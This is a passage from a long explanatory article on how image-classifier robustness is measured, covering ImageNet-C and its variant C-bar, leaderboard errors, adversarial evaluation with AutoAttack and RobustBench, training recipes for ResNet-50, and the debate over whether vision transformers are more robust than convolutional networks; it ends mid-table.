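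They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. A smaller distance correlated with a lower error for 12 of the 15 corruptions (rank correlation above 0.6), but only weakly for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression.

This suggests that methods may do well on ImageNet-C partly because their augmentations look like its corruptions. As a test, Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). They designed 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns, and kept the ten least similar to the originals, at severities that gave a standard ResNet-50 about the same error. They settled the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. These are plain error rates, not mCE:

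| ResNet-50 training method | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-C̄ error | Gain on C | Gain on C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, ties with AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks that don't depend mainly on augmentation. Three did better on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C, and none lost more than 1.1 points, so the new set isn't harder in general.

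Their experiment shows a problem with using results on 15 familiar corruptions as evidence about unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show that augmentation is cheating. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls augmentation a leading approach that consistently improves corruption robustness, and Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule explicitly permits other distortions. Someone who expects motion blur from a camera has good reason to train for it. Mintun and colleagues also call augmentation promising. They found that adding dissimilar augmentations does little harm as long as a similar one is also present, so a broad mixture could prepare a network for many kinds of damage.

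Their remedy is a separate set of corruptions that developers don't use while designing a method. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to the other 15 for this purpose. Tables can also cover more than one set. In May 2022, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added another set, 3D Common Corruptions, to the ImageNet corruption leaderboard in *RobustBench*.

### The ConvNeXt row

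The archived ImageNet-C table on Papers With Code 2 contains one warning about such similarity. The 12th-place entry, with an mCE of 38.8, is labeled "ConvNeXt-XL (Im21k) (augmentation overlap with ImageNet-C)". The ConvNeXt paper doesn't mention an overlap in its account of the robustness tests, so whoever entered the row probably added the warning.

It most likely refers to RandAugment, which ConvNeXt's developers used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations to the training images, and its usual list includes changes to brightness and contrast, which are two of the 15 corruptions. If RandAugment had lowered ConvNeXt-XL's corruption error by 10 points on each of the two, the model's mCE would have fallen by 20 / 15 = 1.3 points. Without that reduction, the model would drop one place. Another operation on the list, "solarize", could add to this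 effect. It inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does, and Mintun and colleagues found that it brings training images closer to that corruption.

But *A ConvNet for the 2020s* also reports results on ImageNet-C̄, where ConvNeXt-XL has an error of 27.1%, the lowest of any model in the comparison, and a standard ResNet-50 has 57.7%. Overlap therefore can't explain most of ConvNeXt-XL's robustness, although its larger training set and images may. When trained only on ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B and the transformer RVT-B* both have an mCE of 46.8 on ImageNet-C, but RVT-B* has the lower error on ImageNet-C̄, at 30.8% compared with 34.4%.

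Putting the warning only on ConvNeXt's row is unfair, because RandAugment is common in recent training recipes and other rows probably deserve the same label. A reader who sees it on one row out of 41 might conclude that the other 40 have no overlap.

### Frozen and fine-tuned networks in one ranking

The four DINOv2 rows in this table, at ranks 1, 4, 19 and 31, come from frozen networks, and most of the others come from fine-tuned ones. DINOv2's best score is 5.6 points ahead of the fine-tuned MAE model, but the gap was 33.2 points when Oquab and colleagues froze both. The table has no fine-tuned DINOv2, so it doesn't show how the two compare when both are fine-tuned.

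Comparisons within Oquab and colleagues' test are much safer, although the networks' pretraining data still differ. The test freezes every network and puts a linear classifier on top. DINOv2 scores 28.2, compared with 43.9 for iBOT, an earlier self-supervised method, and 45.3 for OpenCLIP, which learned from images and captions.

Several other rows contain errors or lack information:

- "DrViT" and "DiscreteViT" have the same score, 46.22, and link to the same paper. They are almost certainly one model under two names, and they take up two places.
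- Two rows for a method called QualNet have no paper and no date.
- "Group-wise Inhibition (ResNet-50)" has a score of 69.6. On Hendrycks and Dietterich's own leaderboard, that score belongs to the method combined with data augmentation. The method alone scores 75.3.

### The adaptation table

Researchers distinguish domain generalisation, in which a model is tested on a new kind of image without preparation, from domain adaptation, in which it may first use unlabelled images of that kind. The archive has a table for each, but the domain adaptation table mixes the two. Its 57 rows are all 41 from the domain generalisation table and all 16 from Papers With Code 2's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on ImageNet-C*. Perhaps the original site treated the two as branches of a broader task and merged their results.

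The five ResNet-50 results are in this merged table:

| Rank | What the ResNet-50 could do during the test | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Learn from its own predictions (RPL) | 50.5 |
| 43 | Learn to make more confident predictions (ENT) | 51.6 |
| 51 | Recompute its statistics from all images | 62.2 |
| 52 | Recompute its statistics from 8 images | 65.0 |
| 57 | Nothing | 76.7 |

A ResNet-50 trained with PRIME and DeepAugment scores 51.3 without any adaptation, which places it between the first two. The three scores are nearly equal, but this network was already robust before the test, while the other two became robust by using the test images.

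Readers can't always tell how much of a score comes from adaptation. The merged table lists the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix at 48.4 and 45.4, both with adaptation, but omits its unadapted score of 53.6. The table with only adapted models is less confusing, but it still ranks networks adapted on eight images alongside networks adapted on thousands.

The merged table on Papers With Code 2 also has a column called "Augmentations", which lists "No" for AugMix and DeepAugment, although both are augmentation methods, and "Yes" for DINOv2. The entries match those under "Extra Data" in the other two tables, so the column heading is wrong.

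Hendrycks and Dietterich's own leaderboard avoids most of these problems by accepting only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet-1k and tested at 224 pixels. It lists the clean error beside each mCE and marks methods that combine several techniques. The baselines still differ, however. The Patch Uniform method scores 74.3, and according to a note under the leaderboard, its developers' own ResNet-50 scored 80.6 without it. The improvement was therefore 6.3 points, rather than the 2.4 that a comparison with the standard ResNet-50's 76.7 would suggest. Hendrycks (2021) also reports 80.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with a different codebase.

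## Adversarial robustness: from each paper's own attacks to a common test

Everyone who tests on ImageNet-C can use the same corrupted images. Tests of adversarial robustness have no such shared set, because the changes that cause errors depend on the network, and the tester must search for them in each image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the search finds no change that causes an error. A weak search misses harmful changes and so overstates robust accuracy.

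Computing robust accuracy exactly is not feasible for large networks. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives only an upper bound, so a network that scores 50% under some attack could have a true robust accuracy anywhere from 0% to 50%. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no harmful change exists for certain images, but these bounds are often far too low.

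### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how they may change the image. In the usual tests, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and a norm limits the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one colour value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it measures their combined size.

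With colour values running from 0 to 1, the standard ℓ∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255. Some papers use an ℓ2 limit of 3 instead. Neither limit is simply stricter than the other. A 224-pixel image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

which is about twice the ℓ2 limit. But the ℓ2 limit lets an attacker turn a black pixel white, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. A network with 30% robust accuracy under one limit is therefore not comparable with a network that has 35% under the other.

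Scores under the same norm but with different limits can't be ranked together either. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Its robust accuracy was 48.0% with a limit of 4/255 and 9.9% with a limit of 8/255.

### The apparent price of accuracy in 2018

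Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models, from AlexNet to NASNet. They didn't fix a limit. For each of 1,000 validation images that a model classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong answer. The larger this change, the more robust the model. AlexNet, with 56.9% accuracy, was the most robust, and the more accurate models tended to need smaller changes. For the ℓ∞ norm they fitted

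change needed = 0.029 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 0.062

This gives 0.038 (about 10 of 255 brightness steps) for AlexNet and 0.011 (about 3 steps) for NASNet, which has 82.7% accuracy. Su and colleagues concluded that there was a clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and that designers who pursued accuracy alone risked making their networks easier to fool.

The formula is weaker evidence than it looks because it was fitted to only six models, all on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other model was both more accurate and more robust. On this frontier a more accurate model is less robust by definition, so the line had to slope downwards and only its steepness is informative. Away from the frontier, a small MobileNet with only 59.1% accuracy was still one of the easiest models to fool.

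All 18 models had also gone through ordinary training. Such models have almost no robustness to compare at the perturbation limits now in use. An ordinary ResNet-50, for example, scores 0.00% at 4/255. Hesse and colleagues found that a strong attack pushed nearly all ordinarily trained models below 10%, so they used weaker attacks to tell them apart.

The picture changes with adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images. These three networks all had such training, and the scores come from the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain:

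| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.9% | 25.3% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| Swin-L | 78.6% | 59.7% |

Here the more accurate network is also the more robust one, so a more accurate design isn't necessarily less robust. But training a given network for robustness still lowers its clean accuracy. In one ResNet-50, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 35.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.5% to 64.0%.

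### How an attack misses errors

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one step many times:

*x* ← *P*(*x* + *η* · sign(∇loss))

The gradient ∇loss shows how to change each colour value to raise the network's loss. The attack moves every value by a small step *η* in that direction, and *P* then brings the picture back within the limit. If the steps are too large or too small, the attack can miss errors.

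The choice of loss matters even more. Attacks usually use the training loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct class. If *p* is almost exactly 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack has no direction to move in and the network looks robust. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the network's logits by 1,000, which changes none of its predictions.

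Croce and Hein designed a loss that ignores such scaling. With the outputs sorted from highest to lowest and the correct class in first place, it is

−(*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*z*₁ − *z*₃)

The new loss is −2/6, or −0.33, for outputs of 10, 8 and 4, and it stays the same if all three are multiplied by 1,000. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 89.5% of the test images correctly under an attack with the usual loss, but none under the same kind of attack with the new loss.

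Papers seldom gave enough detail for readers to judge an attack's strength. The benchmark paper *RoBIC* (2021) repeats the cliché that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images, and adds that papers rarely specify the attack's settings.

### Published defences under a stronger attack

From 2018 on, researchers broke many published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner warned that some defences merely hide the gradient from the attacker. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that new defences could often be broken too, even though several of their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

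Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and they differ from one defence to the next. Croce and Hein instead ran one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, on models from 35 papers. They tested 49 models that always give the same answer for the same image:

- For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than in the original paper.
- For 13, it was lower by more than 10 points.
- For 8 of those 13, it was lower by more than 30 points.

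The remaining model scored 0.03 points above its published figure, which its developers had obtained with an attack that required much more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models with a modified version of AutoAttack, and seven of them lost more than 10 points.

These corrections also changed the order of the methods, as four results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show:

| Training method | Accuracy in its paper | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
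|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Standard adversarial training (2018) | 47.0% | 44.0% |

The two methods with the highest published scores were less robust than the 2018 method they appeared to beat by about 20 points.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The study included only two ImageNet models. On a sample of 1,000 images, one fell from 33.4% to 27.6% under the ℓ∞ limit and the other from 35.1% to 28.3% under the ℓ2 limit. A model that appears to be the first of these later scored 29.2% on a larger sample, so the published figure was probably about four points too high rather than six. These results show that ImageNet scores from before 2020 may be inflated, but not that they were as inflated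 as the worst CIFAR-10 scores.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, and each one works only on the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. **APGD with the usual loss.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far.
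2. **APGD with the new loss.** It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes that the network considers most likely.
3. **FAB.** It looks for the smallest change that would lead to each of those nine classes.
4. **Square Attack.** It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses only the network's outputs, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Using all four matters because each attack did worse than the best one on some models. The second attack was the most reliable, trailing the best by at most 12 points. In their worst cases, FAB trailed by 59 points, Square Attack by 70 and the first attack by 89.

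AutoAttack's settings are all fixed, so two teams that test the same network should get nearly the same score. But a paper that mentions AutoAttack may have used a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images, and its scores are about half a point higher than the official ones. Comparisons within that paper are unaffected, but copying its figures into another table would give its models a small advantage.

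### RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and six colleagues introduced in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The maintainers run the test themselves, so researchers have to give them the trained weights. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. Anyone can download most of the models.

They accept only models that meet three conditions:

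- The model has usable gradients. Rounding the input, for instance, would make the gradient zero and defeat three of the four attacks.
- It gives the same answer every time it sees the same image.
- It doesn't run an optimisation procedure as part of its prediction, because attackers can't easily compute gradients through one.

Croce and colleagues say that defences that break these rules usually make attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the rules could discourage some kinds of research and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test becomes available. Until then, even a randomised defence that worked couldn't appear in the table.

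For ImageNet, the test uses a fixed random sample of 5,000 validation images, since attacking all 50,000 would take too long. Attacking the 5,000 takes 1.6 hours on one graphics processor even for a small ResNet-18. Models may use any image size, and the attacker may change each colour value by at most 4/255 regardless of size. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change, and Croce and colleagues say this makes the search "not fully comparable" between models. They treat image size as a design choice, like the architecture.

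Central testing also makes mistakes easier to fix. Until May 2022, RobustBench cropped the stored ImageNet-C images a second time. When it corrected this for every model, the top two entries in its corruption table swapped places.

### The top of the ImageNet table

The documentation listed 30 ImageNet models for the 4/255 limit in May 2026, including one ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison. The second and fifth come from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), which also introduced a benchmark of its own, ARES-Bench. The top five were:

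| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Date of paper or publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% | December 2023 |
| 2 | ARES, Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | February 2023 |
| 3 | MeanSparse, Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% | June 2024 |
| 4 | MixedNUTS, ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L | 81.48% | 58.50% | August 2024 |
| 5 | ARES, ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% | February 2023 |

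With 5,000 images, the standard error of the top score is

√(0.5968 × 0.4032 / 5,000) = 0.69 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 58.3% to 61.0% and includes the scores of all five models. As with clean accuracy, the gap between two models is more certain than this interval suggests. But MIMIR's lead over the ARES model is only 6 images. That lead would be statistically significant only if there were at most 9 images, out of 5,000, that one model classified correctly under attack and the other did not, which is very unlikely. Randomness in the attack has little effect, as four runs on a ResNet-18 varied by only about 0.01 points.

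ARES uses a different random sample, of only 1,000 validation images. The standard error there is about 1.5 points for a score near 60%, so the 95% interval extends 3 points either way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give AutoAttack results on this sample for 19 models from the RobustBench list. The top two change places:

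| Model | RobustBench, 5,000 images | ARES sample, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIR, Swin-L | 59.68% | 61.4% |
| ARES, Swin-L | 59.56% | 62.3% |

All 19 models score higher on the ARES sample, by 1.6 points on average. The smaller sample apparently contains slightly easier images, a normal chance result with so few of them. A new model that scored 60.5% on the ARES images would seem to beat every model in the RobustBench table, even though both of these models scored higher on the same images.

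### Same attack, different training

Testing models with the same attack removes one reason for misleading comparisons, but the models still differ in other ways. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that RobustBench entries vary in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images, so a reader can't tell how much the training method contributed. Four entries with the same architecture, Swin-B, have robust accuracies of 38.3%, 51.6%, 55.9% and 56.2%, so factors other than architecture can have a large effect.

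Entries can also depend on one another. According to Reznik and colleagues, the two MeanSparse models and MixedNUTS reuse the trained ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L from the ARES paper. Three of the top six entries are thus modifications of two others, so the ranking contains less independent evidence for robust designs than its number of entries suggests.

One remedy is to hold more of the training constant across methods. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared methods using the same architectures, image alterations and threat models. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the network's uncertainty estimates less useful for detecting its mistakes. This matters if a system passes uncertain cases to a person, because that person wouldn't see the errors the network made with confidence. The standard RobustBench score doesn't measure how well uncertainty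 estimates identify mistakes.

### Defences that a fixed attack can't judge

Once everyone knows the test, developers can tune their defences to it, deliberately or not. A model may also satisfy all the rules and still be unusually hard for the test's attacks to break. Croce and colleagues found such a case in k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. When the maintainers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.4%.

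Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, had already found many errors that the three attacks with full access to the model missed, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three, and RobustBench marks the model's result as possibly unreliable.

Croce and colleagues also address overfitting more broadly by inviting outside attacks. If anyone finds a lower score for a listed model, the table shows it as the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack result. They regard the two kinds of test as complementary, because AutoAttack gives every model the same minimum test and adaptive attacks can correct individual scores. For the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, an additional attack lowered the score only from 66.58% to 66.56%. This is reassuring about that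 model, but a score is corrected only if someone attacks the model, and a mid-table entry may get little attention.

AttackBench, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), tests the attacks themselves. It runs many attacks on the same models and records the lowest robust accuracy that any of them achieves at each size of change. It then scores each attack from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to these lowest accuracies across all sizes. A high score means that no other attack in the collection does much better, though a stronger one may exist outside it.

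RobustBench seems to have changed little recently. The newest ImageNet papers in its documentation are from 2024, and its latest news item is from May 2022. The March 2026 snapshot that *Auto-ART* (2026) used for its experiments still had AutoAttack scores at 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Researchers still treat the site as the reference. *VanillaBench* (2026), for example, took its robust models from there.

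### Robust within one limit

A high score at 4/255 under the ℓ∞ norm is evidence only of robustness within that limit. *Auto-ART* measured ten CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found that the worst result across norms was on average 23.5 points below the result for a single norm. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* also criticises benchmarks that judge a model at a single point.

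Resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary image corruptions such as fog. In the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 74.4% of images with heavy fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly classify only 22.0% to 38.8%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all corruption types on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-C the documentation lists an adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 at 36.1% accuracy and an ordinary ResNet-50 at 39.5%.

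Reznik and colleagues tested robust classifiers outside the limit. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers labelled differently, for instance as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. Four leading classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target them. The average had to be 50% because the two classifiers always disagreed, but a classifier that judged as people do would have scored far above the others, and none did. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

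Seventeen other RobustBench models, which were not used to make the pictures, did better. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for pictures very close to real photographs.

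## Training recipes: how a retrained baseline changes a comparison

PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, offers two sets of trained weights for the ResNet-50 architecture. Its documentation reports a top-1 accuracy of 76.130% for the old weights and 80.858% for the new ones, and PyTorch attributes the improvement to a new training recipe. The test also changed slightly. PyTorch resizes images to the usual 256 pixels before the central crop for the old weights, but to 232 pixels for the new ones, so the new crop keeps more of the edges.

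A program that requests the best available weights now gets the new ones, and the documentation warns that this choice may change between versions. "PyTorch's ResNet-50" in a paper can therefore mean the network with either the old or the new weights. A new design that scores 79% would beat the network with the old weights by almost three points but lose to the one with the new weights by almost two.

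### Three new recipes for ResNet-50

Wightman and colleagues looked for the best way to train an unmodified ResNet-50 for testing at 224 pixels. They published three recipes for different computing budgets:

| Recipe | Epochs | Training image size | Time on four graphics processors | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet paper | 90 | 224 pixels | | 75.3% |
| PyTorch, old weights | 90 | 224 pixels | | 76.1% |
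| A3 | 100 | 160 pixels | 15 hours | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 pixels | 55 hours | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 224 pixels | 110 hours | 80.4% |

All three new recipes replace the original optimiser with LAMB, which works well with large batches. They lower the learning rate gradually instead of dividing it by ten every 30 epochs, as the original recipe did. They also distort the training images with RandAugment and mix pairs of images together.

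The recipe also replaces the usual loss, which makes the network divide a total probability of 1 among the classes, with one that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. A picture mixed from a dog and a car therefore counts as containing both. With the other A2 settings unchanged, ResNet-50 reached 79.85% accuracy with the new loss and 79.18% with the usual one.

The remaining differences depend on the length of training. A1 and A2 randomly skip some layers during training and put several altered copies of an image in each batch. A3 does neither, because both slow down early training. Only A1 uses label smoothing.

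Wightman and colleagues then trained other architectures with the same recipes, without adjusting any settings. Several of these architectures had claimed an advantage over ResNet-50:

| Architecture | Earlier accuracy | Accuracy with A1 | Earlier lead over ResNet-50 | Lead with A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 80.4% | | |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 80.0% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 77.0% | 1.0 | −3.4 |
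| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6% | 80.5% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3% | 80.7% | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The new recipe, A1, improved ResNet-50 by 4.3 points, more than any of the newer designs had gained over it. Most of their leads came from being compared with a weakly trained ResNet-50. SE-ResNet-50 trails ResNet-50 by 0.4 points with A1 but leads by 0.3 with A2, so which model scores higher depends on the recipe. EfficientNet-B0 is a special case because it has only a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters and nobody had tuned A1 for it.

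Wightman and colleagues ran A2 with 100 random seeds to measure the effect of chance. Accuracy averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points and a range from 79.50% to 79.98%. Publishing only the best run would therefore raise the reported accuracy by about a quarter of a point over the average. The best seed on the validation images was not the best on ImageNetV2, so its lead was at least partly noise.

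The new recipe helped much less after fine-tuning on other datasets. A1's lead over the old PyTorch weights was 0.7 points on a dataset of animal and plant species, 0.2 on car models, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and zero on flowers. The differences were small partly because scores on flowers and CIFAR-10 were already around 98%.

### What the main ingredients do

Longer training gives a network more time to memorise its images as well as learn from them, so longer recipes usually need stronger image distortions. Moving from the A2 recipe to the longer A1 recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.6 points but lowered EfficientNet-B4's by 0.8.

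**Mixing images** is commonly done with Mixup, which blends two pictures like a double exposure, or CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. In both cases the network has to recognise both objects. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, found that CutMix raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy by just 0.3 points, but raised its accuracy from 19.7% to 49.1% under an attack that covers up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. CutMix had already trained the network to recognise partly covered objects. A training method that hardly affects the ordinary leaderboard can therefore decide a robustness comparison.

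**Label smoothing** keeps a network's predictions from becoming overconfident. With the usual loss, it lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to about 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes. In Wightman and colleagues' tests, it raised A1 by 0.16 points, lowered A2 by 0.27 and made almost no difference to A3. The gain for A1 is about the size of the typical difference between two seeds.

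**A larger test resolution** corrects a mismatch in object size between training and testing. Training programs usually crop a random part of each picture and enlarge it, so objects look bigger in training than in testing. Larger test images bring objects closer to their size in training. ResNet-50s trained with A1 and A2 improve when tested above 224 pixels. The one trained with A3 doesn't, because that recipe already trains at 160 pixels and tests at 224.

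### The claim that transformers are more robust

In 2021, several papers reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues found that transformers resisted small adversarial changes better, and argued that they rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* reached a similar conclusion for attacks that limit the norm of the change.

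In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) extended the claim to corruptions and distribution shift. They compared ViT with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets, after pretraining on similar data. ViT-L/16 had an mCE of 45.5, against 58.3 for a BiT model of comparable size. On ImageNet-A, the transformer's accuracy was 28.1%, which they reported as 4.3 times BiT's. They attributed the difference to pretraining and to self-attention between patches.

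Bai and colleagues objected that comparisons of robustness between convolutional networks and transformers were often unfair. A typical comparison matched a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters against a ViT-B with 86 million, and the two models had been trained on different data, for different numbers of epochs and with different augmentation.

### The matched experiment

Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters, after training both for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k alone. The models' clean accuracies were 76.9% and 76.8%.

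Without adversarial training, the transformer did slightly better than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 0.001 (about a quarter of one brightness step), with 22.1% accuracy to ResNet-50's 17.8%. At the standard limit of 4/255, both scored zero.

After adversarial training, DeiT-S scored 35.50% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 26.41%, which at first seemed to confirm the transformer's advantage. Bai and colleagues then changed ResNet-50's activation function, the simple operation a network applies to its numbers between layers. They replaced the usual ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a sharp corner there, with GELU, the smooth curve of similar shape that DeiT-S uses. With GELU, ResNet-50 scored 35.51%. The remaining difference of 0.01 points is five of the 50,000 validation images.

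Bai and colleagues describe this as convolutional networks adopting the transformers' training recipe, but an activation function is usually considered part of the architecture. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser and became unstable with the transformer's strong augmentation. DeiT-S needed its augmentation to increase gradually over the first ten epochs; otherwise it scored only about 4% under a weaker attack. The two networks therefore became equally robust with the same activation function but different training recipes.

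On shifted and corrupted images, the transformer kept its lead. The table includes Stylized-ImageNet, a set of pictures repainted so that an object's shape remains but its texture doesn't:

| Network and recipe | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (mCE, lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S's recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
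| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

Bai and colleagues concluded from these results that the transformer's self-attention-like architecture, rather than the training recipe, was the key to the gap. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, because the best recipe closed more than half of the gap on both ImageNet-C (5.6 of 9.9 points) and Stylized-ImageNet (2.5 of 4.7). It closed only about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A, but that test is biased against ResNet-50s.

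After 300 epochs, DeiT-S also had a lower mCE than ResNet-101 (42.8 compared with 45.8), although ResNet-101 has twice as many parameters and was slightly more accurate on clean images. Bai and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to imitate DeiT-S's outputs, but its mCE was still 54.2. These experiments show that some difference in architecture matters, but not which one, since a transformer differs from a ResNet in much more than self-attention.

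### Convolutional networks with borrowed parts

Two of the same researchers then helped to show that self-attention wasn't necessary. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, trained networks of about DeiT-S's computing cost with DeiT's standard 300-epoch recipe. They started from updated ResNets and made three changes inspired by transformers:

1. They cut the image into separate patches 16 pixels wide at the input, where a ResNet uses overlapping filters.
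2. They enlarged the filters inside the network from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11, so that each one covers more of the image.
3. They removed two of the three activation layers and two of the three normalisation layers in each block.

The best of their four designs beat DeiT-S on every shifted test set:

| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
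|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% | 9.9% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Updated ResNet | 79.7% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% | 12.9% |
| With all three changes | 79.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% | 20.2% |

The updated ResNet did better than the transformer on renditions and sketches before any of the three changes. Large patches alone lowered the ResNet's mCE to 43.9 but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing layers alone lowered mCE to 45.0 and raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

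The other three designs also beat DeiT-S on all four shifted sets, though by only 0.5 to 1.2 points on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues used results on these same test sets to choose details such as which layers to remove, while DeiT-S had no comparable search. This selection could explain part of the smallest leads, but it is unlikely to explain the gains of four to seven points on ImageNet-R. Three of the four designs also beat the larger DeiT-B on all four sets when built at its size, but for that comparison Wang and colleagues used ConvNeXt's recipe, so the training no longer matched.

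### Comparing each family at its best

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, criticised the matched experiment from the other side. Cutting DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and removing some of its regularisation had weakened the transformer, so the result was of limited use to someone choosing the best model. They therefore took published networks with their own recipes, nearly all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and tested them with the same preprocessing. The best comparison is between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which have 196 and 195 million parameters:

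| Test set | ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | Swin-L (transformer) | ViT-L/16 (transformer) |
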